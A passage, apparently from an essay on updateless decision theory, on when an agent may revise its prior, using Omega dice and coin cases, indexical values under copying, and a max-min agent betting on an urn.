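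Kosoy allows for this kind of learning in her reply about the authority of the past self. Sometimes the past self has reason to trust the present self's reasoning more than its own. For example, an agent may run experiments on a computer and use the results to revise its beliefs about the outside world. Taken alone, those beliefs will not appear to follow the usual update rule, but the rule applies again if the agent includes the results in its model as evidence. The earlier self can want its successor to use the answer to a calculation without knowing that answer itself.

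### When the prior itself was a mistake

Sometimes an agent discovers that it chose its prior badly, although it has learned nothing new about the world. Suppose Omega rolls three dice and will pay $10,000 if they all show six, but only if it predicts that the agent would pay $100 if they didn't. A careless agent reasons that there will either be three sixes or not, and gives each case a probability of 1/2. The dice don't all show six, and Omega asks for the $100. Before paying, the agent notices that the correct probability was 1/216, so the policy of paying had an expected value of about −$53 from the start.

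A closed-minded agent pays because that was the best plan under its original prior, while an open-minded agent corrects the prior and refuses. One of the proposal's originators later confirmed, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that the idea had always included revising a prior after reflecting on how to choose one, as well as after discovering new possibilities. In their original post, Macé and colleagues left open which principles an agent should use to choose a prior and how it should revise those principles.

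An agent risks finding fault with its prior only because it dislikes the outcome. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) opens with a case that makes this tempting. An agent pays Omega after a coin lands tails. A week later, Omega returns and asks for payment again, based on the same toss. The prior still gives each side a probability of 1/2, so the calculation is the same and the agent pays again. If Omega came back every week for a year, the agent would pay $5,200 for a single toss whose result it already knew.

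The agent with the dice has a reason to revise its prior that the agent with the coin lacks. Someone could have shown the dice agent its error before the roll, and it would have accepted the correction without knowing whether this would save it money. The agent with the coin has learned only that the coin landed tails, which its prior already allowed for. If it now changes the prior to favour tails, it is updating on the result. Checking whether an agent would have accepted the correction beforehand is less useful when the agent notices a fault only because of what it observes, as Alice did when the predictor dared.

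Dai's list includes a problem that revising the probabilities can't solve. People appear to have *indexical* values: they care especially about themselves, whoever they turn out to be. Suppose an agent will be copied, and the first copy can then give up $10 so that the second gets $20. Before the copying, the agent doesn't know which copy it will be, so it favours the exchange. Afterwards, the first copy knows who it is and would rather keep the $10. Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by assuming a utility function that doesn't change when the agent learns who it is. An agent with indexical values can therefore follow the theory only by giving them up, and Dai doesn't know what people, who seem to have such values, should do.

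The max-min agent faces the same choice of standpoint when it reconsiders its set of priors. Suppose that, after hearing "not yellow", it remembers that the person who filled the urn had only 20 black balls. The probability of black was therefore at most 2/9. Under the corrected set of priors, the plan to bet on red was worth 7/9 and the plan to bet on black 2/3, so an open-minded agent switches to red. Its earlier self would have made the same correction before the draw. If the agent has learned only that the ball is not yellow, it has no such reason to switch, because its plan already specified what to do after that report.
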